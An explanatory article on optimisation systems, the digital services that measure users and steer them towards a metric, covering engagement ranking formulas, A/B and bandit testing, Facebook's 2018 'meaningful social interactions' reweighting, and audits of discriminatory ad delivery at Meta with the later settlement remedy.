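# Optimisation systems: how digital services that measure and steer their users can sort people, manipulate them and concentrate resources

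## What is an optimisation system, and how does it differ from an information system?

An optimisation system is a digital service that uses continuous feedback from its users and surroundings to adjust both itself and them towards a numerical objective. Common examples are video feeds, ride-hailing apps, advertising networks and navigation apps. *POTs*, a short 2018 workshop paper by Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa of KU Leuven in Belgium, introduced the term in this sense. It contrasted optimisation systems with the older idea of an information system, which stores, processes, transports and organises information about a world it does not set out to change. The provider is the firm that runs a service and chooses its objective.

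A printed road map is an information system, and a navigation app is an optimisation system. A publisher surveys the roads, prints the map and sells it. The driver chooses the route, the publisher never finds out which one, and the map stays the same however many cars take a short cut. A navigation app also contains a map, but its provider measures the traffic through drivers' phones. Google uses aggregate location data from people navigating with Google Maps to work out road conditions. According to Google's developer documentation, short routes depend largely on current information, while the distant parts of long routes rely more on historical patterns. When the main road slows down, the app sends some drivers along a side street, which changes the traffic it measures. Those drivers slow the side street, the app detects the slowdown through their phones, and the next driver may get a different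 route.

### From boxed software to services

Optimisation systems grew out of a change in how firms sell and build software. *Privacy Research Paradigms, Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn* (Gürses, 2016) illustrates this change with two Microsoft products. The boxed version of Word ran entirely on the buyer's computer. The buyer paid in advance, needed the right hardware and put up with cumbersome updates, but kept control of the program. With Office 365, the provider handles updates on its own servers and customers pay as they use it. The single purchase becomes a transaction that continues for as long as the customer uses the software. Gürses listed more intensive tracking and the pooling of data among the consequences.

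*Privacy after the Agile Turn* (Gürses and van Hoboken, 2018) describes three shifts that have transformed most of the software industry. Firms now deliver software as a service. They have moved software and hardware into the cloud, which is computing power, storage and ready-made software that customers rent over the internet from large operators. Development has also become agile, which means teams release small changes in short cycles and revise their plans as they go.

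*Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020) describes the older "waterfall" process, in which a team specified, designed, built, verified, deployed and maintained a program, in that order. Agile teams repeat most of that sequence every few weeks, or several times a day. Teams had an economic reason to switch. Maintenance takes about 60 percent of the cost of software, and 60 percent of that goes on adding new functions to old programs, so more than a third of all spending already went on changing software after its release.

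Providers working in short cycles need a quick way to tell whether a change was an improvement. If a service runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can run a controlled experiment, or A/B test, showing two versions to randomly chosen users and comparing a number such as clicks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting between three days and three months.

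This helps to explain why Gürses and van Hoboken regard data as part of software development itself, apart from any money it might make. Even a provider with no advertising would want to record what its users do, because its engineers use the record to decide what to build next. Users see little of this. Gürses's slides show a picture-album service that uses separate services for payment, maps, analytics, A/B testing and advertising, among others. Kostova and colleagues point out that the data flows and parallel versions behind such a service are invisible from outside, and that no single designer controls the whole.

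### The thesis of 2018

Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa drew a stronger conclusion from this history, that digital systems had become "layers of technologies metricized under the authority of objective functions". An objective function is a formula for the quantity that a provider sets a system to maximise or minimise, such as travel time for a navigation app or revenue for an advertising network. They argued that providers use these functions to decide which features to keep, how to use the cloud, how users interact with the service and how the user base should grow.

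Earlier information systems organised knowledge and made it accessible, and the paper associates them with the risk of surveillance. Optimisation systems treat the world as something to "sense and co-create". They sense by measuring what people do, and co-create by changing what people do next, through a route, a price or the order of a list. Then they measure again. According to the paper, providers do this to extract as much economic value as they can, but the same kind of loop can serve other aims. A hospital, for example, could use one to shorten its waiting times.

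Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, a longer paper with the same short title, put the mechanism into mathematics. They describe the world at time *t* by a state *s*, which includes the roads, the cars and the app's own records. Somebody performs an action *a*, for instance by asking for a route, and the system returns a response *r*. The provider gets a benefit *B* from the result. The algorithm then searches for the rule for choosing responses that makes the expected total benefit *V* as large as possible:

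$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, B(s_t, a_t, r_t)\Big]$$

The symbol E stands for an average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. A map publisher does not calculate an average of future benefits in this way. This is a model of co-creation because it also assumes that the next state depends on the current state, the action and the response together, so each response helps to produce the world in which the system will give its next one.

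Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results, but that nobody can run ordinary experiments long enough to observe them. Providers therefore rely on metrics, which are measured numbers that stand in for a goal. Many common metrics measure engagement, meaning activity on a service such as clicks, comments, shares, time spent and return visits.

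The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou gives a small example in its *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Its engineers cared most about two online measures, time spent in the app and a figure for use over seven days. They instead rewarded their recommendation model for the playing time of each video, because playing time is the most plentiful signal and correlates closely with those measures. Raw seconds would favour long videos, so the engineers scored each playing time against the same user's record with videos of similar length. Playing time is feedback, which is information about the effect of a system's output that returns to the system as input.

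Some effects of an optimisation system never return to it as input. They can include externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision that caused them. Leonia, New Jersey, lies beside a bridge into New York City, and the navigation app Waze sent so many drivers through it that the town became crowded at rush hour. Overdorf and colleagues model Leonia as taking four minutes to cross, and they assume that Waze sends cars through as soon as the same trip on the highway takes longer. The objective includes travel time but not noise, danger or the town's bill for repairing and policing its roads.

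Leonia also shows why the authors thought research on privacy and fairness had missed something. Waze could keep every driver's location secret and serve all its drivers equally well, and Leonia's streets would be just as full. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about fairness. Fairness methods usually examine an algorithm's inputs and outputs, and Waze has no explicit way to get input from people who don't use the app but suffer from its routes.

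Gürses and colleagues attribute three main harms to optimisation systems. Social sorting means dividing people into categories that receive different treatment, prices or opportunities. Mass manipulation means steering many people's choices in ways they are unaware of and would not endorse. Asymmetrical concentration of resources means that data, computing power and money build up with providers and away from users, workers and smaller firms. They also name majority dominance and minority erasure, but define neither. The longer paper comes closest to an explanation when it describes algorithms that reach high overall accuracy by favouring the most likely answer, and misclassify minorities in doing so. The workshop paper attributes the harms to inadequate objective functions, which it sorts into seven kinds, and proposes that affected people build their own protective tools.

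The workshop paper provides little evidence for the harms. It is a position paper whose examples come from location services: Waze, the ride-hailing firm Uber, and the mobile game Pokémon Go, in which players in cities find more creatures and resources than players in the countryside. Several of its references are press reports. The paper also says that surveillance systems and optimisation systems both concentrate data and processing power, so this harm does not distinguish the two.

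### How new is this?

The 2018 papers define optimisation systems inconsistently. In the longer paper, Overdorf and colleagues include any system whose operation relies on an optimisation algorithm, a definition that covers systems older than the web. The definition in the position paper on fairness also requires real-time feedback from users, interaction with the surroundings, and variables that change constantly. Both papers count banks that decide on loans as examples, although a bank that refits its credit model once a year would meet only the broader definition.

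In the early 1960s, American Airlines began researching how to earn more from its seats. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992) describes how the company divided the problem into overbooking, allocating discount fares and managing traffic across its network. The paper estimates the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years. *American Airlines*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, quotes the premise behind the approach, that "all customers were not created equal".

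Direct mail worked similarly. *Optimal Selection for Direct Mail* (1995) gave firms a method of social sorting, a formula for choosing which households to mail so as to maximise expected profit. The rule is to keep adding households until the cost of one more letter equals its expected return. If a letter costs $1 and a reply earns $20, the firm should write to every household with at least a 5 percent chance of replying and leave out the rest.

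Current systems do this far faster and for far more people. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's advertising system, which serves more than 400 million users. It selects ads in under a tenth of a second and logs how each user reacts. The system trains continuously on those logs and updates the live model in real time. Its objective is revenue, and like the airline it treats some customers as more valuable than others. Training gives more weight to examples from users with a higher long-term advertising value, and more to purchases than to clicks. In A/B tests the system raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2 percent over its predecessor. That predecessor was also a machine-learning recommender, so the figure does not show how much revenue optimisation adds compared with none.

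Speed shortens the time between an effect and the response to it. A direct mailer had to wait for the post. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports cutting the overhead of updating a recommendation model from over 20 minutes to less than a second, which is quick enough for a user's last few taps to influence what comes next. Scale lets a provider detect differences too slight to show up in a small sample. With continuous feedback, the system also adapts to changes in behaviour that it helped to cause. Direct-mail researchers already knew that a letter today affects the chance of a reply to the next one, but they could act on this only from one mailing to the next.

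Perhaps the larger change is in what the provider can vary. An airline could change its fares and the number of seats on offer at each, but every passenger boarded the same aircraft. The provider of a digital service can vary the product itself, down to the order of a list for one person at one moment. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that goes further. The system, also in use in Kuaishou's advertising, models users' interests from their live behaviour, generates personalised videos to match and adds them to a growing stock. The term "co-create", which in 2018 mostly meant shifting traffic and prices, applies almost literally to this system.

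The thesis is correct as a claim about a large change of degree, but it is overstated where it suggests that earlier commercial systems only described the world. American Airlines' reservation system both recorded bookings and steered passengers.

### Where the distinction blurs

A service is an optimisation system only when its provider uses measurements of people's reactions to choose the next intervention, in pursuit of an objective. Neither continuous measurement nor influence is enough on its own. A weather service measures the sky all day, but its forecasts do not change the weather. A traffic bulletin on the radio influences drivers, but the station does not adjust its bulletins to lower a particular number.

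Search engines are typical information systems, even though they also have a feedback loop. Somebody who looks up a train time wants a fact about the world, and the engine stores and organises pages to supply it. The provider also uses what users do to adjust the ranking, which in turn affects what they do next. Sigerson and colleagues take as their standard problem predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users over six months, given a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits. They note that this description fits search engines as well as recommenders.

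An experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which Sigerson and colleagues cite from 2013, shows how closely informing users and optimising their behaviour are connected. Engineers deliberately made the results less relevant. Users spent more effort refining their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A provider that counted queries in the first weeks could have mistaken the worse search engine for the better one, whereas counting return visits would have given it a commercial reason to inform people well.

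One practical test is to ask what would make the output change. A library catalogue changes when the library buys or loses a book. Search results can change even when every page on the web stays the same, because the provider has found an order that scores better on its metric. By that test most large services are both kinds of system, so it is better to apply the test to each part of a service. In a navigation app, the position of a street is information, and the choice of route is optimisation. Chatbots may be another example. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that their standard problem may have a counterpart in chatbots, where the provider would adjust the language model or its standing instructions instead of a ranking.

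## How does a service turn its users' behaviour into its next decision?

A service turns behaviour into decisions through a feedback loop. It logs what users do, and its engineers choose a number to improve. A model then predicts how each user will react to each option, and a formula ranks the options. The provider tests versions of the formula against each other, and users' reactions to the winning version become the data for the next round.

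### Making behaviour recordable

A computer can only use activity that it can record. The loop therefore begins when an organisation rearranges what people do so that computers can track it in real time. The computer scientist Philip Agre named this process "capture" in 1994, in *Surveillance and capture*. He contrasted it with the surveillance model of privacy, which is based on the idea of somebody watching and draws on the history of secret police forces.

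In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) divided capture into five stages and illustrated them with a library. An analyst first breaks lending down into basic elements, such as patrons, books, checking out and returning. The analyst then writes a "grammar", a set of formal rules that covers every permitted sequence of those actions. Next, the library imposes the grammar on its visitors, for instance by using a theft detector and a guard to stop books leaving before they are checked out. It adds bar codes and scanners to record each step. The library can then use the accumulated records for other purposes, including marketing, giving advice and evaluating performance.

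Recording behaviour is much easier online, because users act through commands that the service has already defined. Friends can respond to each other's news in many ways, but a "like" button turns a response into a single event that a computer can count.

Agre also described a short cut: designers can impose no grammar and instead guess people's interests from rough clues. One experimental display used a camera to watch passers-by and treated a glance as interest in the topic on the screen. Agre thought such guesses were fine while mistakes did little harm, but expected trouble once the system's choices mattered to people, because nobody had meant the glance as a command. Current feeds rely heavily on this kind of clue. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public explanation of the feed, lists how long a user will spend looking at a post as one of the system's significant predictions.

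### Keeping a log

The service writes each event to a log, usually with the time, the user and what was on the screen. These logs grow quickly. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

Logging users' behaviour also changes products that have no feed. *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility* (Aho, 2025) follows Nintendo's fighting game series Super Smash Bros. The 2001 game came on a disc and sent no data back. Expert players discovered tricks that its designers had not intended, such as "wavedashing", a diagonal dodge into the ground that makes a character slide. Nintendo removed the tricks from the next game, in 2008, and expert players gradually went back to the old disc,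 which Nintendo could not change.

The games released since 2014 share usage data by default and accept updates. Nintendo updated the 2018 game 28 times in its first three years, and the first major update made 139 adjustments to the characters. Aho argues that connected products move control from users to designers, and that A/B tests turn users into research subjects. Aho seems right about control, but players also gained from the updates, which strengthened weak characters and fixed faults. Players of the 2014 game mostly reacted to its updates neutrally or positively.

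### Choosing what to count

Engineers have to decide which logged events count as success. A provider cannot trace revenue or users' satisfaction back to a single post, but as Narayanan explains, every post shown to a user produces some feedback on engagement.

The choice of metric affects what people make as well as what they see. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. In 2016 its researchers reported training their model on completed views instead of thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. Kuaishou's engineers used much the same reasoning in 2025 to reward their model for playing time.

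Narayanan objects that the most plentiful signals are those users give with the least thought. A viewer may linger on an angry video, enjoy it and regret it later, but the log will record only that they lingered.

### Predicting reactions and ranking the options

Given a user and a post, the model estimates the probability of each possible reaction, mostly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Scoring every post on a large platform would take too long, so a quicker process first narrows the options to a few hundred.

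These predictions are not very accurate for any one person. According to Narayanan, as of 2023 users engaged with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. The predictions are much more useful in aggregate, because a small improvement applies to billions of choices.

The service next combines the probabilities into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

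Here *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction, *w* is the weight the provider gives it, and the sum runs over all reactions *i*. Suppose a service has two posts to show, a friend's holiday photo and an argument about politics, and counts only likes and comments. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 30 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
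|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 0.5% | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Political argument | 5% | 2% | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

The argument ranks first when comments have a weight of 30, but the photo ranks first when they have a weight of 10. The order changes at a weight of about 17, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. The user is far more likely to like the photo than to react to the argument in any way, so a high rank doesn't mean that most people would respond.

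Current systems work like this too. X (2026) says that, as of May 2026, its "For You" feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to annoy the user moves down. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, to keep the feed varied.

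Services now leave more of this work to the model. In 2010 Facebook's engineers estimated how much more engaging a photo was than text and set that value by hand. X has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, and uses a model derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, to judge relevance. But the provider still chooses the weights in the final sum, and X's description doesn't give their values. Without them, someone who knows the formula can't tell which of the two posts in the table would rank higher. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged the release less transparent than it might first appear.

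### Comparing versions

To decide whether 30 or 10 is the better weight, a provider can run a controlled experiment and compare, say, the share of users who return the next day. The two groups will differ a little by luck alone. If a share *p* of users return and each group, or "arm", has *n* people, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of that luck, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

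With 40 percent of users returning and 1,000,000 people per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is about 0.07 percentage points. Analysts usually take a difference seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors. A change of 0.2 points is nearly three standard errors, so the provider can detect it. With 1,000 people per arm, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and an improvement of 0.2 points, or two extra people, is too small to distinguish from chance. Halving the error takes four times as many users, which gives large services an advantage.

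The more tests a service runs, the more false positives it gets. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a change that does nothing will appear to have an effect about one time in twenty. If a platform ran 10,000 tests in a year, the low end of the range Sigerson and colleagues report for large platforms, and none of the changes had any effect, it would still see about 250 apparent improvements and 250 apparent declines.

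Delayed effects are harder to deal with than noise. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan cites this as one of the few questions important enough for such a long test. Most tests end long before such an effect could appear.

In an ordinary A/B test, half the participants get the worse version until the end. Bandit algorithms reduce that share by moving users towards the better version while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler trying to find the best machine without wasting too many coins on the others.

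One common rule, Thompson sampling, gives each version a share of new users equal to the current probability that it is the best. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users returned under version A and 430 of 1,000 under version B. The gap of 3 percentage points is only about 1.4 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant in an ordinary test. But B still has a roughly 91 percent probability of being better, so about 91 percent of the next users get B. The rest get A, in case the early result was luck. A contextual bandit makes this choice separately for different kinds of user or situation, so it can show B more often in the evening and A more often at work.

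Bandit algorithms need quick feedback. A click comes within seconds and can influence the next assignment, but if a user quits six months later, the algorithm has already finished. Moving from A/B tests to bandits therefore tends to favour short-term metrics, unless the provider finds an early signal that reliably predicts the long-term outcome.

### Facebook's reweighting of 2018

Facebook's News Feed is an unusually well-documented example because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents about it. In January 2018 the head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that Facebook would start to favour posts that people were likely to discuss with friends, and show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as better for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the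 service.

Facebook had a commercial motive too. The Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A comment of about five different words could count as significant, according to Metz's 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and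 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger could earn nine points. A reply to an event invitation could earn 30 points according to Hagey and Horwitz, but 15 according to Metz.

Staff had little more than a month to set these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with text received the same 30 points as a comment.

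By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments, and in tests in August 2018 it mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but Metz, citing an internal note from 2019, reports that people were spending more time looking at their News Feeds. The metric also worked badly in some places. By April 2018 it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

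Facebook's researchers then found that the formula rewarded anger. In November 2018 one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites. BuzzFeed's chief executive had already complained that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had spread widely while its news videos and articles about animals struggled. In a 2019 report, researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50 to 80 percent.

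This evidence varies in strength. Facebook's own data link negative comments to clicks, but this is only a correlation. The claim about Polish politics rests on a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has reasons to blame an algorithm for its tone. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, because its traffic fell 13 percent in the first half of 2018. A company spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Whether angrier posts changed anyone's opinions is a separate question.

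Facebook tested the new formula three times before the launch, at various strengths, on a subset of users, but did not foresee this. The likely reason is that publishers and parties write the same posts for users in a test as for everybody else, so they had little reason to adapt until the new ranking applied to the whole audience. Narayanan points out more generally that experiments on users assume each person behaves independently of the others. When a change alters what everybody posts, people in both the test and control groups see the result, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

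The later corrections were piecemeal. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to attract further down a chain of reshares, after tests showed that the change reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to Stepanov, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if it materially lowered MSI, a metric originally meant to serve users' well-being.

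Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but no published document settles whether it did. Facebook cut the "angry" emoji from five points to 1.5 and planned to reduce it to zero that October. Staff had considered 0.5 instead, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts.

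### The same loop behind the screen

Providers use the same kind of loop to run their computers. In automatic scaling, for example, software rents more servers when demand rises and gives them up when it falls. A common rule multiplies the current number of servers by the measured load and divides by the target load. If ten servers are running at 90 percent of capacity and the target is 60 percent, the rule gives 10 × 90 / 60 = 15 servers.

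The objective here is often to minimise cost per request while keeping delay below a limit. Suppose each server costs $1 an hour and those 15 handle 900,000 requests an hour, or about $17 per million requests. At night, demand falls to 300,000 requests an hour. Keeping all 15 servers running would raise the cost to $50 per million, so the software cuts the number of servers to five, which returns the cost to about $17.

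Engineers also put new features behind switches, which let them turn a feature on for 1 percent of users without releasing a new program. Kostova and colleagues list such switches alongside A/B tests and "canary" tests, in which a provider sends a small share of its traffic to a new version and checks for problems before sending more. Providers use the same tools to increase clicks and to make the system run better, and they may have to weigh one aim against the other. For example, a larger ranking model might raise engagement by 0.1 percent but double the cost of each request.

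In the longer *POTs* paper, Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues count this management of cloud and hardware as part of what makes a service an optimisation system. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but managing servers carries different risks from steering people. Publishers and political parties change their behaviour to get a better score, which servers do not do. Processor load is also close to what the engineer cares about, while a comment is a poor measure of a meaningful friendship.

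### Who bears the risk of an experiment?

Canary tests exist because new versions can do damage, and the users who get the new version first take that risk for everybody else, usually without knowing it. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raised this concern about systems that run experiments automatically, particularly in fields such as transport and health care. A bandit learns by deliberately giving some people an option that currently looks worse. That might only be a dull article in a news feed, but a navigation app could send someone down an unfamiliar road at night. Kulynych and colleagues argue that this kind of exploration can put some users unfairly at risk even when the algorithm meets a formal standard of equal treatment.

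The main reply is that changing a service without a test is also risky. Suppose a new feature harms one user in 500. A test on a million people harms 2,000, while an untested launch to 100 million harms 200,000. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found that people often overlook this comparison. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people frequently rated an experiment comparing two policies as inappropriate even when they thought it appropriate to impose either one on everyone without a test.

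The reply is convincing when the provider would have launched the change anyway and an informed user would accept either version. It does not cover Bing's experiment with deliberately worse search results, because Microsoft had no plan to give those results to everyone. Meyer and colleagues found that people judge experiments inconsistently, but this is no evidence that any particular experiment is safe.

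The arithmetic also assumes that the provider measures the harm and stops when it finds it. If the feature harms one user in 500 but raises the number of return visits, a provider that looks only at return visits will harm the 2,000 in the test and then launch the feature to the other 99 million users. A bandit would spread it faster, moving more people to the harmful version every hour, perhaps without anybody at the company reviewing the decision. Harm to people outside the service is even easier to miss. The residents of Leonia are in neither arm of a test of Waze's routes, so an experiment that compares drivers' travel times would not count them.

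## How does optimisation sort people without being told to?

An optimisation system can sort people without any rule about sex, race or age. It only has to predict that different groups will react differently and then give each person whatever scores best. Most of the evidence comes from online advertising, because researchers can buy ads and measure who receives them.

### From postcodes to predictions

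The sociologist David Lyon popularised the term "social sorting" with *Surveillance as Social Sorting*, a 2003 collection of essays. He wanted critics of surveillance to focus less on watching and more on classifying. Organisations collect personal data to put people into categories, which influence who gets an offer, a loan or extra attention from a security guard.

In geodemographics, a marketing firm groups neighbourhoods whose residents have similar incomes, ages and habits, then treats each household as typical of its neighbourhood. A well-paid person on a poor street might therefore never get an offer for a good credit card. In a chapter on classifying people by place, David Phillips and Michael Curry called the impulse behind such grouping the "phenetic urge", after a school of biology that classifies organisms by how much they resemble each other, regardless of ancestry.

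In geodemographics, an analyst draws up the categories, and a critic can at least ask to see them. An ad system that optimises for clicks doesn't need predefined categories to sort people. It estimates how each user will respond to each ad, and the sorting results from millions of separate auctions.

### How an auction divides an audience

Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, the provider runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta ranks the ads:

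$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad, and the model predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Two rival ads are worth $0.12 and $0.18 per view for every viewer. This example leaves out the quality score to keep the sums simple.

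| Viewer | Value of the job ad | Value of the best rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | $10 × 2% = $0.20 | $0.18 | Job ad |
| Woman | $10 × 1% = $0.10 | $0.18 | Rival |

The employer targeted both men and women, but the job ad wins the auction for every man and for none of the women. In an audience of a million men and a million women, 30,000 people would click on the ad if they saw it, but it isn't shown to the 10,000 of them who are women.

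Real auctions are less extreme, because predictions and rival ads vary from person to person. The employer could show the ad to the women by bidding more than $18 per click, but it would first have to notice the problem. Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf and doesn't report the individual bids.

Competition can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. If women also clicked 2 percent of the time, but another advertiser's ad was worth $0.25 per view when shown to women, the job ad would still reach only men. A system that stops showing an ad to women gets no more evidence about whether they would click, so a wrong prediction can last.

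### The 2019 experiment

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to the discrimination. Until then, researchers had suspected that delivery skewed audiences but had not established why.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to test whether an ad's content affects who sees it. They ran ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed only the content. Facebook reported the gender of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to create and upload audiences in which the white voters lived in one set of regions and the Black voters in another. Facebook's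 breakdown by region then gave them an approximate breakdown by race.

In a test that varied only an ad's daily budget, the audience was over 55 percent men when the budget was very low and under 45 percent men when it was high. This fits the idea that women are more expensive to reach, so low-budget ads lose the auctions for them.

The ad's content mattered far more. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75 percent men and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90 percent women, mostly because of the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through, the audiences reversed within about an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

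Researchers tested whether software was analysing the pictures in ads by making some of them 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience for invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects was still about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for those with stereotypically female subjects. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose the audience.

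The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber job ads, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver ads. For housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51 to over 72 percent.

The evidence of a skew is the gap between ads that ran together and faced the same competition, not how far each audience was from an even split. A plain ad with no housing content, which ran alongside the housing ads, also reached an audience that was roughly 72 percent Black. Ali and colleagues cautioned that they could draw conclusions only about their own ads, which they had set to optimise for clicks. An employer who optimised for completed applications might get a different audience.

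### Later audits

Those results are now seven years old, but later tests have mostly had similar results. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) lists several of them. Brody led the legal team that developed the lawsuit in the title, so the list comes from one side of the argument.

A construction workers' union bought ads that featured women and set no gender target, yet two thirds of the audience were men. The evidence on credit is weaker. Carnegie Mellon researchers found that 58 percent of neutrally targeted credit ads reached a larger share of men than of women. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, which tested job ads on Facebook and Google, also reported discriminatory delivery.

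Imana and two other researchers at the University of Southern California controlled for qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They compared ads for pairs of jobs that needed the same skills but employed different proportions of men and women, such as delivering for Domino's and delivering for Instacart. On Facebook, ads for the jobs that employed a larger share of men were also shown to a larger share of men. The researchers found no significant gender skew when they ran such pairs on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large ad system can work without one.

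According to Brody, Princeton researchers found in 2024 that Meta's system tended to show public colleges' ads to white users and for-profit colleges' ads to Black users, even though the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

### The settlement and the correction

Meta and the US government settled the housing case in June 2022. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS, to correct the delivery of housing ads. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

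The VRS compares two shares for each group *g*. The first, *e*, is the group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw over the previous 30 days. The second, *d*, is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |e_g - d_g|$$

If men and women in the worked example normally see equal numbers of ads, *e* is 0.5 for each, while *d* is 1 for men and 0 for women. The variance is therefore 0.5, so half of the ad's views would have to move from men to women. The settlement requires the gender variance to be below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and the race variance to be below 10 percent for 81 percent of those ads.

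Meta doesn't know its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The remedy for sorting therefore relies on the same kind of inference from place that Phillips and Curry described. Meta takes gender from what users report and leaves views by people of unknown gender out of the calculation. *Into the Unknown* (2026) deals with how to correct delivery when demographic data are missing.

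When the variance is too high, the VRS changes the bids. In the example, it could raise the bid for women from $10 to just over $18, which would win the auctions to show them the ad, but at a higher price. It could also lower the bid for men, but below $9 the ad would lose those auctions too, and the two groups would be equal because neither would see the job ad.

The settlement does not rule out this second route, which economists call levelling down. Imana and colleagues found other gaps. The target counts views rather than people, so Meta could improve its score by showing one ad repeatedly to the same few women. It also gives an ad with 1,000 views the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet it by correcting mainly small campaigns. The terms permit these practices, but the researchers did not show that Meta had used them deliberately.

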